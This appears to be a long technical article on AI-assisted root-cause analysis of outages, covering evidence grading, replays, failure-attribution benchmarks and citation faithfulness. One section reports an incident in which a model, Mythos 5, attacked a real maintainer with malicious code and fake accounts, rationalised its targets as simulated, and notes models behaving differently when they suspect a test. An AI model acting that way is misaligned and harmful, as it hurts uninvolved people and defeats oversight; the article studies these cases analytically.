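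EviRCA's large lead over RCA-Agent also does not show that models should not explore the data. Bi and colleagues class RCA-Agent as an agent with a prescribed investigation, because the part that plans never sees the data. They left EviRCA out of their comparison because it needs a hand-written adapter for each system, so it has no score to compare with Codex's. In Gopal and Krishnan's experiment, fixed extraction alone and an agent that wrote its own code both scored 27.94% on the bank's cases. On one part of the marketplace data, fixed extraction scored 14.10% and the agent scored 16.67%. Adding rules for telling faults apart, which the researchers had derived from labelled past failures, raised fixed extraction's score on that part to 35.90%.

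Both sides agree that code should do the arithmetic. An earlier post, *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025), describes how Microsoft's agent at first had to find anomalies by reading long lists of metrics in its prompt, which was the largest source of tool failures. The failures stopped after the team let the model write code to find the anomalies and read only the results. Even the later post acknowledges that engineers had good reason to distrust queries written by a model, since models invent table names and guess at columns.

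A system could also use both approaches by running a fixed program first on every incident and then letting the model add its own queries, each recorded as in Docent. For the shop, the program would always report the deployment and the state of the connection pool, and the model could also query how many orders came in at ten o'clock.

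## The case for treating a cause as unconfirmed until it is tested

Suppose the query about orders shows that customers placed twice as many at ten o'clock as on the day before. This supports the sale as a possible cause. But version 42 still went live less than four minutes before the timeout, and the engineer doesn't know what would have happened without the sale or without the new version, so both remain plausible causes.

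A claim that one event caused another depends on what would have happened without the first event, and a log records only what did happen. This is the main reason for the view that a report should present any cause as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it or ruled out the other plausible causes.

### Three causes that would produce the same lines

A connection leak, a surge in traffic and a slow database all fit the shop's log, and the restart rules out none of them. To tell them apart, an engineer needs measurements that the six lines don't contain:

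| Suspected cause | Orders per minute | How long requests hold a connection | Pool in the hour after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection leak | Normal | Normal for most, forever for a few | Fills slowly |
| Traffic surge | High | About normal | Fills quickly while the surge lasts |
| Slow database | Normal | Long for all of them | Fills quickly while the database is slow |

The log contains nothing from the first two columns and only L6 for the third, so quoting more of it would not help.

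Anthropic has a recurring outage of this kind. The servers that run its Claude models cache intermediate results for each prompt so they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new word. When the cache breaks, the servers have to reprocess many prompts at once. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the company, describes the resulting graph. Requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together.

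Every time he asked Claude about this graph, it answered that traffic had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. Engineers can add the correction to the model's standing instructions, but he expects the model to keep confusing correlation with causation elsewhere. New colleagues are likely to believe the capacity explanation too. A report with this mistake could still quote its evidence accurately, because requests did double. Asking the model again would not expose the error either, since it gave the same wrong answer each time.

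### Four grades of conclusion

A report can make the difference visible by giving each conclusion a grade:

| Grade | What it requires | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Log lines establish it, directly or by simple arithmetic | Payments timed out at 10:01:44 |
| Inferred | It would explain the logged events, but nobody has tested it | The timeout in L3 caused the checkout error in L4 |
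| Confirmed | A test supports it, or other evidence rules out its rivals | Version 42 filled the pool, if a replay bears this out |
| Undetermined | Several explanations fit about equally well, or none does | What filled the pool |

US intelligence agencies have a similar rule. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required reviews of how well analysts handle evidence and uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later set standards for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). One standard, according to ODNI's *Objectivity*, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. *ICD 203* also requires them to remain aware of their own reasoning and consider alternatives.

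The 2007 version of the directive told analysts to state their level of confidence in each judgment but did not define the levels. The US National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies then used the term "confidence" inconsistently. A log report that gives a cause "high confidence" has the same problem, because a reader can't tell how that differs from medium confidence. Calling the cause "confirmed" is more useful, provided the report names the test.

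Accident investigators separate evidence from conclusions by putting them in different parts of a report. The US National Transportation Safety Board sets out the facts of a crash, then its analysis, and then its findings and the probable cause. Its preliminary reports, which come out within weeks, contain facts but no probable cause.

Neither institution can usually repeat the event it is explaining. The NTSB can test an engine or run a simulation, but it can't fly the same plane into the same storm. Software engineers can often rerun a failure, so "confirmed" can be a stricter grade for them than for an intelligence analyst.

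### What should raise a grade

Evidence should raise a claim's grade only if the rival explanations predict it less well. If the shop's engineers find that requests held their connections for the usual time, the slow database becomes an unlikely cause, and the report can move from "undetermined" to an inferred cause. To call that cause confirmed, they need a replay or evidence that rules out every other serious candidate. Elimination is riskier because it works only if the true cause was among the candidates.

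A repair can work even if the suspected cause is wrong. Doubling the connection pool to 100 might end the timeouts whether they came from a surge in traffic, a slow database or, for a while, a connection leak. A successful repair confirms a cause only if it changes that factor and no others.

Agreement between models doesn't confirm a cause either, because they may be prone to the same errors. Amazon's Kiro team, which makes AI coding tools, puts ambiguous questions from its own incidents to models from three companies. The team treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). This is a sensible use of several models, and it doesn't require treating their agreement as proof.

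Palcuie's team instructs Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain in an incident report, and the report is not official until staff have resolved every to-do. Palcuie says the model's sense of its own uncertainty is imperfect, so a confident mistake can still get through without a to-do. He urges engineers to review these drafts before sharing them. He has seen unreviewed drafts spread through a company, and a model that later reads them as a record of past incidents will repeat their errors.

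### How a replay confirms a cause

To test version 42, the shop's engineers could record the traffic from the morning of the outage and send it through versions 41 and 42 of checkout ten times each. They would keep everything else the same, including the payments service, the database and the size of the pool. Suppose payments times out in nine of the ten runs with version 42 and one of the ten with version 41.

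Fisher's exact test measures how surprising that split would be if the version made no difference. In that case, the ten failures could equally well have fallen on any ten of the 20 runs, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten runs from 20. In 100 of these, exactly nine failures fall on version 42, because there are ten ways to pick the version 42 run that passed and ten ways to pick the version 41 run that failed. In one more, all ten fall on version 42. A two-sided test also counts the 101 equally lopsided splits in the opposite direction:

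p = (100 + 1 + 1 + 100) / 184,756 ≈ 0.001

If the version made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about once in 900 experiments. The probability that version 42 was harmless is a different figure, because it also depends on how plausible the cause was before the experiment.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of runs. If the engineers made only three runs with each version, and all three failed with version 42 and none with version 41, p would be 2/20, or 0.1, so even the clearest possible result would be fairly weak evidence. With four runs each, the same pattern would give 2/70, or about 0.03.

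The replay shows that version 42 made timeouts more likely under that morning's traffic, but it doesn't confirm the model's original claim that version 42 leaked connections. Timeouts would also have become more likely if version 42 sent each payment request twice. To confirm a leak, the engineers could repair the suspected code, leave the rest of version 42 as it was and run the replay again.

### How UK AISI tested an explanation for an attack

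UK AISI used replays to investigate a much more serious event. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains. In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them, so perhaps it attacked because it lacked evidence that they were real.

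If so, giving it that evidence should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited the summary to include clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They tried nine versions of the summary, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, and ran each 25 times. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions, so no real person was at risk. In the same situations, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

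After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued to attack just as often, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. So a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, at least in these replays.

A finding of "no effect" is convincing only if the set-up can detect an effect. This one detected an effect when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications. The number of runs with an attack fell from 25 out of 25 to 3. The researchers still found those three worrying, but the drop shows that the model was responding to the edited summary.

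Järviniemi and colleagues propose instead that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on with the task. In its answers about whether the maintainer was real, they found many invalid justifications, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which is good evidence for an inferred cause. They also suggest that training may have favoured such reasoning because it helps to complete tasks, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect, since they lack information about the training. Confirming the role of training would probably require training a model differently and running the same test.

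Where a replay starts also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, a new run from the beginning would go well 79% of the time even if nothing were changed. An investigator who made a change would need 13 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them by luck fell below 5%. UK AISI avoided this problem by starting replays at a point from which the model attacked consistently, but these replays can't show what led the model to that point.

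Mythos 5's own summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced in every version of the replay, including the one with no clarifications. The results therefore don't show how much those words contributed to the original attack.

Replays are also less reliable for AI agents because an agent, unlike a database, may notice the simulation and behave differently than it would in a real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main results on the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. They think Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacking partly because it suspected a test of its alignment.

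### Who&When and the decisive error

Most agent failures are more ordinary, such as a wrong answer to a research question. When several agents work together, developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify both from a failure log. The logs come from 127 multi-agent systems.

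The task is to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake such that the agents would have succeeded if they had acted correctly at that point. Calling a mistake decisive is therefore a claim about what would happen in a rerun with that mistake corrected, but nobody carried out the reruns. Instead, annotators read the logs independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The benchmark's official answers are thus inferred causes themselves, though they are used to mark other inferred causes right or wrong.

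At first, leading models found the right step less than 10% of the time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the test with a prompt that numbered the steps and included a short reminder of the annotators' guidance. On the benchmark's hand-crafted systems, these changes raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 6% to 24%.

The researchers then reviewed 29 of the cases and doubted the official answer in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen. GPT-5 found the official step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 doubtful ones. The samples are small, but the gap is so wide that problems with the answer key probably explain much of the low scores.

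Later researchers have kept the goal but changed how they measure success. *DCFA* (2026) still looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces MP-Bench, a set of 289 failures with expert labels that allow for more than one view of what went wrong. This makes scoring fairer when a model gives a reasonable answer that differs from the official one, but the labels still come from people reading logs.

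Developers should also check what a published score measures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports both "step accuracy" and "agent accuracy". A model that names the right agent but the wrong step still gets credit for agent accuracy. If one agent takes most of the steps, it could be easy to guess the right agent.

### DoVer's tests of its own explanations

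DoVer, short for "do then verify", tests explanations of a failed run by changing the run. It splits the run into separate attempts, and a language model proposes a faulty step in each. The model then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step. DoVer restores everything before that step and resumes the run from the edited message, three times for each edit.

It sorts the explanations by what happens next:

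- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edited instruction and get more than 20% further through the task's key milestones.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and although the agents carry out the instruction in at least two, they make no more than 20% progress.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, which usually means that the agents did not do what the edited instruction asked.

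Ma and colleagues applied this to Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator instructs the others, such as one that browses the web. They tested 234 explanations across three sets of research tasks. DoVer validated 49 of them, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, or 53%, were inconclusive.

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. Checking the log would have been enough to reject this explanation, and would have taken much less work than three reruns.

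In one inconclusive case, the agent had to find a link at the bottom of an article. DoVer told it to go straight there, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page, so the run did not properly test the explanation. The researchers later gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs. DoVer could then solve this case and two other inconclusive cases.

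The validated cases are also uncertain, because agents behave differently from run to run and some failed runs would succeed on a second try without an edit. Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failures, and their main results don't include unedited reruns. If each unedited rerun had a 20% chance of success, DoVer would validate about one useless edit in ten, because at least two out of three reruns would succeed that often.

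On the two harder sets of tasks, Magentic-One succeeded at its first attempt in 7% and 10% of cases, and edited reruns of the failed tasks succeeded 17.6% of the time on both. Luck is unlikely to account for all of the reruns' successes. On the easier set, the first attempt succeeded in 42% of cases and the edited reruns in only 27.5%. The tasks that failed were presumably harder than average, so unedited reruns would succeed less than 42% of the time, but nobody knows how much less, so the edits may have helped a lot on this set or hardly at all.

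The researchers also tried two methods that ask a model to criticise and improve the final answer. Neither rescued any of 26 failed cases, whereas 17.6% of DoVer's reruns on the same set succeeded. This suggests that returning to an earlier point in the run helps, but it does not show that the point DoVer chose was the cause. A better instruction can also get around a problem without correcting it. In many cases, several different edits each rescued the same failed task, which is hard to reconcile with there being one decisive error.

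### When nobody can run the test again

A log is usually not enough for a replay. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because these contained only the agents' messages. To resume a run halfway through, they also needed its state at each step, such as the text each model had received and the pages the browser had visited. They reran the tasks with software that saved this state and collected new failures. A team that wants to test causes later has to save the state of its runs before anything goes wrong.

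Sometimes the original system is no longer available for a replay. According to the abstract of Vanessa Huerta Granda's QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), companies update their models, change prompts and give agents new tools, so the system may be different by the time an investigation ends. In other cases, a replay would harm people or cost too much.

Engineers can then look for differences that already exist in the data. Somarouthu describes an incident in which a new model appeared to be short of capacity everywhere. Amazon runs its models in isolated groups of servers called cells. The team's agent matched each error to the cell that had handled the request, and it traced 96.5% of the errors to just two cells. A general shortage should have affected the others as well, so this was strong evidence against it. The agent next checked whether the two cells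 had unequal quotas, and this exposed a bug in another system on which they depended. (Somarouthu also writes that the remaining cells had no errors at all, which leaves the other 3.5% unexplained.)

The incident that opens the same post is less clear. The agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm went off, and Somarouthu reports that it had ruled out "every competing hypothesis". But the diagnosis gave two possible causes for the stalling responses, a production bug or capacity scaling, and the engineer on call had to choose between them. On the four grades above, the agent had narrowed down the causes, but the answer was still undetermined. The post is also a vendor's account of its own product, and the company chose which two incidents to describe.

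A rollback can serve as a rough test during an outage. Palcuie asks Claude what changed shortly before an incident. When Claude reports that it has found the root cause, he treats the answer as a list of perhaps three possibilities. If one of them is a recent release that is easy to roll back, he rolls it back and checks whether the errors fall. In the shop, however, the sale might end just as the engineers restore version 41. They could guard against this by checking that orders were still high when the timeouts stopped.

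As this example shows, engineers do not have to confirm a cause before acting on it. Waiting for 20 replays while customers can't pay would be unreasonable, and an unnecessary rollback may do very little harm. The grade determines what goes in the report afterwards and whether the team can close the case.

The danger is greater when an AI agent makes the repairs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects that agents will one day respond to a complicated outage with repairs that make it worse, and will call in engineers only after those repairs have failed. The engineers would then have to work out the effects of the repairs as well as the original fault. If the log records each repair with the cause it was meant to address, they at least have a list of changes to undo.

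### Whether a failure has one root cause

Some incident researchers reject the search for a root cause altogether. The best-known statement of this position is *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short 1998 essay by Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields. Cook argued that complex systems always contain many small faults, but have enough defences that no single fault can cause a disaster. Since an accident requires several faults to combine, he concluded that naming one as the root cause reflects people's wish for something specific to blame rather than how the accident happened.

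One of Palcuie's incidents fits this description. On New Year's Eve, Claude's servers began to return errors, and Claude traced them to a fault in the code that processes images. The code had been running for weeks without trouble, but that night about 200 accounts each started sending requests with exactly 22 images, which triggered the fault. Claude found that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created with the same email pattern, and it concluded that the real problem was fraud. The requests caused errors only because the code was faulty, though the fault might have gone unnoticed for months without the fraud. Another contributing cause was that Anthropic had let someone create accounts at a rate of nine a minute.

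Replays don't remove this difficulty, and they can even hide it. Suppose that ordinary traffic in the shop keeps 20 connections busy, that the sale doubles the number of orders, and that version 42 sends each payment request twice. The pool has 50 connections:

| | Ordinary traffic | Sale traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Version 41 | 20 needed | 40 needed |
| Version 42 | 40 needed | 80 needed, so payments times out |

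An engineer replays the sale with version 41, sees no timeouts, and confirms version 42 as the cause. A colleague replays ordinary traffic with version 42, also sees no timeouts, and confirms the sale as the cause. A third engineer enlarges the pool to 100, and the timeouts stop again. All three experiments are sound, and each engineer could write a report naming a different root cause. They would have to test all four combinations of version and traffic to learn that the outage needed both the new version and the sale.

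The best reply to Cook is to claim less for a confirmed cause. A replay shows that a factor made a difference under the test conditions, not that it was the only one that did. A report can therefore list several causes, each with its own grade and test conditions. The NTSB's statements of probable cause, for example, often name contributing factors alongside the main one. The team can then choose which cause to fix by comparing costs. For the shop, removing the duplicate payment requests is clearly better than cancelling the sale.

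This answers the objection about single causes but only part of Cook's concern. Palcuie thinks the deeper explanation for an outage is always the company processes that allowed it, never the release or the code change. He adds that Claude doesn't know, for instance, why a team never tested its backup database. Nobody can replay an outage with a different company culture, so a report that includes only causes a replay can confirm will give more weight to faulty code than to missing tests, rushed reviews and understaffed teams. Those organisational causes belong in the report as inferred causes, supported by interviews and past incidents.

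## Do the quotations exist, and do they support the claims?

A report can grade the timeout in L3 as "observed" only if L3 is in the log and shows that the timeout happened. Researchers have measured how often models' quotations meet both conditions, but mostly using medical guidelines and Wikipedia articles rather than logs.

The most detailed test is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University. It gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model had written the questions from passages in four American clinical guidelines, so the guidelines contained every answer. Another model picked the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same ones. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short quotation from a section.

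The researchers counted a sentence as a claim if it made at least one checkable clinical statement, so a single "claim" could contain several facts. They checked whether a quotation followed each claim, and a program searched the cited section for the quoted text, allowing for small differences in formatting and for ellipses. An LLM judge then decided whether the genuine quotations gave the claim full support. Three of the models show how differently this can turn out:

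| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 568 | 345 |
| Claims with a genuine quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 563 (99.1%) | 195 (56.5%) |
| Claims with full support | 244 (37.1%) | 445 (78.3%) | 86 (24.9%) |
| Claims with full support after a search for missing evidence | 560 (85.1%) | 527 (92.8%) | 133 (38.6%) |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the section it cited, but most covered only part of the claim. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

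GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, did about twice as well and had the highest score of the 14. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed at an earlier stage. It left a quarter of its claims without a quotation, and 31% of the quotations it gave failed the match. Some of these failures were formatting errors, since Haiku often put quotations within its sentences instead of after them. When it attached a genuine quotation to a claim, the claim was fully supported 44% of the time, compared with 38% for Opus 5. How accurately a model copies quotations is therefore a poor guide to whether it quotes enough to support its claims.

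### What the quotations leave out

The judge sorted the shortfalls into four kinds. Across all 14 models there were 3,145 of them. The log lines below are invented to show what each kind would look like in a report on an outage, while the shares come from the medical test:

| Kind of shortfall | Quoted text | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "timeout acquiring connection" | Payments timed out because the pool was full | 86.6% |
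| Inflated strength | "possible connection leak" | Payments leaked connections | 9.3% |
| Inflated scope | "timeouts for customers in Spain" | All customers had timeouts | 3.7% |
| Association turned into cause | "errors correlate with version 42" | Version 42 caused the errors | 0.4% |

The 0.4% covers only invented causes where the quotation itself stated an association, so it doesn't mean that models rarely invent causes. If the quotation didn't mention the link, the judge counted the cause as an unsupported addition. Log lines almost never state associations, so nearly every invented cause in a log report would count as an addition under these rules. A team that borrows the scheme for logs should count unsupported causes separately.

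An addition may be invented, or it may be a true detail whose evidence the model didn't quote. To find out which was more common, Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections the answering model had read. For Opus 5, it found passages as evidence for 316 of 345 partly supported claims with additions, and a program confirmed that the passages were genuine. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, use the term "citation failure" for cases where an answer is helpful but the model doesn't cite all the evidence for it. They distinguish this from a flawed answer, for which complete evidence cannot exist.

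Of the remaining 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims, 54 overstated something in the quotation, 29 added a detail that the search could not find, 13 had no genuine quotation, and two had a quotation that supported no part of the claim. The 85.1% figure is less reliable than the 37.1% because the model that searched for the passages also judged whether they established the whole claim, and the researchers report no human check of those judgments.

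A similar search could be useful for log reports. Suppose a model writes that payments timed out while its pool was nearly full because version 42 leaked connections, and quotes only L3, which mentions neither the pool nor the leak. A search of the log would find L2 for the pool but nothing for the leak, so the reader would know to be suspicious of the leak.

Opus 5 also puts more into each sentence. Of its claims with a genuine quotation, 52% were at least 35 words long, compared with 11% for GPT-5 mini. If Opus 5 had written short, medium and long claims in GPT-5 mini's proportions and kept its own success rate at each length, about 51% would have had full support instead of 38%. Length would then account for about a third of the gap between the two models. Splitting long sentences into single claims should help, but it probably won't be enough.

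### How much depends on the instructions and the judge

The original instructions asked for a "SHORT" quotation, which may have encouraged models to leave things out of their quotations. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", quotations became about 27% longer. Among claims with genuine quotations, the share that was fully supported rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. As a share of all claims, fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini.

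Some of Opus 5's gain may be due to chance. Two more runs with the original instructions gave 43.4% and 43.2%, so the 37.1% was the lowest of three results. GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, did worse with the new wording. It attached genuine quotations to fewer claims, and its share of claims with full support fell from 13.2% to 8.3%.

Two of the paper's authors graded 70 of the judge's cases without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the judge in 91% of cases and the other in 89%, about as often as they agreed with each other. In every disagreement, the judge had been stricter. Of the cases the judge called partially supported, the two authors rated 13 to 17% as fully supported. If that holds for Opus 5, its true rate of full support in the first run is about 45 to 47%.

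A different judge, Grok 4.3, was even stricter than the original. Among claims with a genuine quotation, it rated 30% of Opus 5's and 66% of GPT-5 mini's as fully supported, compared with 38% and 79% from the original judge. The exact percentages therefore depend on the judge, but every judge the researchers tried found a large gap between the two models.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for example because the guideline supporting it is out of date, and that one without full support can be right. Similarly, a report can quote a server's timestamps accurately and still get the order of events wrong if the server's clock is wrong.

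### What may carry over to logs

For strong models, the finding about copying probably applies to logs too, because a log line is no harder to copy than a sentence from a guideline. But this assumes that the line is in the text the model receives, and that the model doesn't confuse it with thousands of similar ones.

Claims about logs may be harder to support fully. One sentence in a guideline can contain a recommendation, the reason for it and the patients it applies to, whereas L3 records a single event. Claims about logs will therefore often need several quotations, which gives a model more chances to omit one. The medical questions were also unusually easy to answer with full support because the guidelines always contained the answer, but the shop's log does not contain the cause of the outage.

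The closest measurements on real logs cover only parts of the problem. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark of ways to shorten logs before a model diagnoses a failure, includes the share of valid quotations in its main score. The score also rewards naming the right category of failure and the relevant files, so a model could improve its total while its quotations got worse. Some of the methods replace the log with another model's summary, so the diagnosing model can quote the log exactly only where the summary kept the original wording.

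A study of Apache Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, comes closer to measuring whether the evidence supports the claims. In *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka* (2026), one person graded 300 diagnoses by GPT-4.1 mini without knowing which of three retrieval methods had supplied the evidence. The grader judged whether the retrieved logs supported the explanation and, separately, whether the answer introduced an unsupported causal claim. The second judgment separates invented causes from other additions, which the medical scheme groups together. But the grader judged each explanation as a whole, and the model cited its evidence by rank and didn't have to quote it.

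*GSAR* (2026) proposes a more detailed record of evidence for AI agents that diagnose failures. Each claim has a label for the kind of evidence behind it and a list of references, which may be empty. A reference can point to a tool's raw output or to an earlier claim, so readers could see when one claim is based on another, as can happen in Docent's summaries.

Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so others could run the same checks on system logs or agent transcripts. They would need to write new questions and new instructions for the judge, because the current instructions refer to clinical evidence.

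### When the model has to find its own sources

The Johns Hopkins test gave all 14 models the source text. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave eight older models only a hypothesis, such as "diabetes causes renal disease", and asked whether published research supported it. A model that answered yes had to name three papers and give an exact quotation from each.

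The models named 369 papers in total, of which 103 existed. Only nine of the real papers came with an exact quotation that supported the hypothesis. Seven of the nine were from GPT-4o, which gave real quotations for 41% of its real papers, compared with 0 to 4% for the other models. When invented papers are included, GPT-4o gave a real quotation for 15% of the papers it named.

Five of the eight models gave the right yes-or-no answer for 12 of the 17 hypotheses. A model that always said yes would have got 11 right, because clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses to be true. GPT-4o had the best quotations but got only nine right, the fewest of any model.

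The study is small, and its models are older than most of those in the Johns Hopkins test, so the two are only roughly comparable. But according to their own responses, five of the eight models did not search for documents, and asking for exact quotations could not make up for that. An AI agent can face a similar problem in a long investigation if it has replaced its early history with a summary and then quotes a log line it read hours before. It should reopen the log and copy the line from there.

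### Whether the quotation came after the conclusion

GopherCite wrote each claim before its quotation. Similarly, a model can answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization". The paper defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced the statement.

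The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words from an answer, added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The added words are not evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before.

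Later tests found lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, altering relevant passages the model had not cited. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited his biography. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

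Khan and Bhuyan also compared each altered run with one that had no planted words, a control that the 2024 study lacked. When they used passages that the model was already citing for something else, the model cited all of them without the planted words and 79 to 90% of them somewhere in its answer with the planted words, so the high rate was not an effect of the planting. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers, and none of them cited more faithfully.

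Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent reading of these results. Once the words are in the passage, a model instructed to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoided this ambiguity by replacing a value, usually a date, in all the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that relies on the passages will repeat the false value, while one that relies on memory will give the original. In six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The four larger models cited passages for 89–100% of those claims. For instance, when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

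Ignoring a date like that is partly good judgement. With changes of only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. These lower figures are probably closer to the rates for ordinary sources.

Abbas and colleagues also found that standard software for judging support could not tell which claims came from memory. They consider this unavoidable because a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. The edited passages no longer contained the original value, so the cited text contradicted the claim, and the software missed it. For one of the models, searching the cited passages for the value would have caught all 35 claims from memory and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the other cited claims. A rule requiring exact quotations should catch such cases too. Neither check would help when the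 passage and the model's memory agree, which is the more usual situation.

According to Abbas and colleagues, *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the inner workings of one 8-billion-parameter model and found that it produced its citations alongside its answer, using shallow cues. That would explain why a few planted words can change a citation without changing the answer.

A private log is not in a model's training data, so the 5000 ms payment wait is unlikely to have come from there. But the training data does include many outages caused by new releases, so the model could name version 42 as the cause without relying on the log. A team could test this by moving the deployment in L1 to half an hour after the outage and asking for a new report. If the model still named version 42, the timing in L1 could not have been the basis for that conclusion.

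L3 establishes the timeout in either order, but the order matters for establishing a cause, which the quotations only partly support.

### Whether gathering evidence first changes the answer

If a model often settles on its answer first, it might help to make it go through the evidence beforehand. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this in addition to having the model write an ordinary first draft. The model reads each retrieved passage separately, decides whether it is useful and writes down what it contributes to the answer. Another program removes statements that the passages don't support, and the model combines the rest into a final answer. The extracted evidence is in the model's own words, so this is not quite a test of quotations.

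The researchers removed one part at a time, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Version | Share of expected answers found | Citation quality (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6% | 77.7 |
| Without the first draft | 39.2% | 73.6 |
| Without reading passages separately | 38.6% | 75.4 |
| Without the support check | 41.6% | 68.9 |

Reading the passages separately improved the answer by about three points, while the support check improved the citations but barely changed the answer. Similarly, a check on a log report could improve its quotations without improving its diagnosis.

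The full system did not improve answers to every kind of question. On one set that requires combining facts from several passages, it found 8.4% of the expected answers with Llama 3, compared with 12.2% for ordinary prompting, though two Qwen models improved slightly. A model that processes one passage at a time can miss connections between passages, and diagnosing an outage usually depends on such connections.

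One of the simpler methods in the same comparison is closer to a quotation rule. The model answers using only verbatim extracts from the passages. Averaged over four sets of questions, all five models scored lower with the extracts than with the full passages, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. The extracts may have left out something the answer needed. A system that collects log lines before diagnosing a failure should therefore also let the model read the log around them.

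## Do quoted log lines lead to the right root cause?

Nokia has tested a system that quotes log lines and also reads the lines around them. Engineers who maintain mobile network equipment work through tickets that each describe a fault and include logs. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system investigates a ticket and drafts a report on what caused the fault and how to fix it. The system combines a quotation rule with fixed code that selects the log lines. The researchers compared its reports with engineers' conclusions on 987 real tickets.

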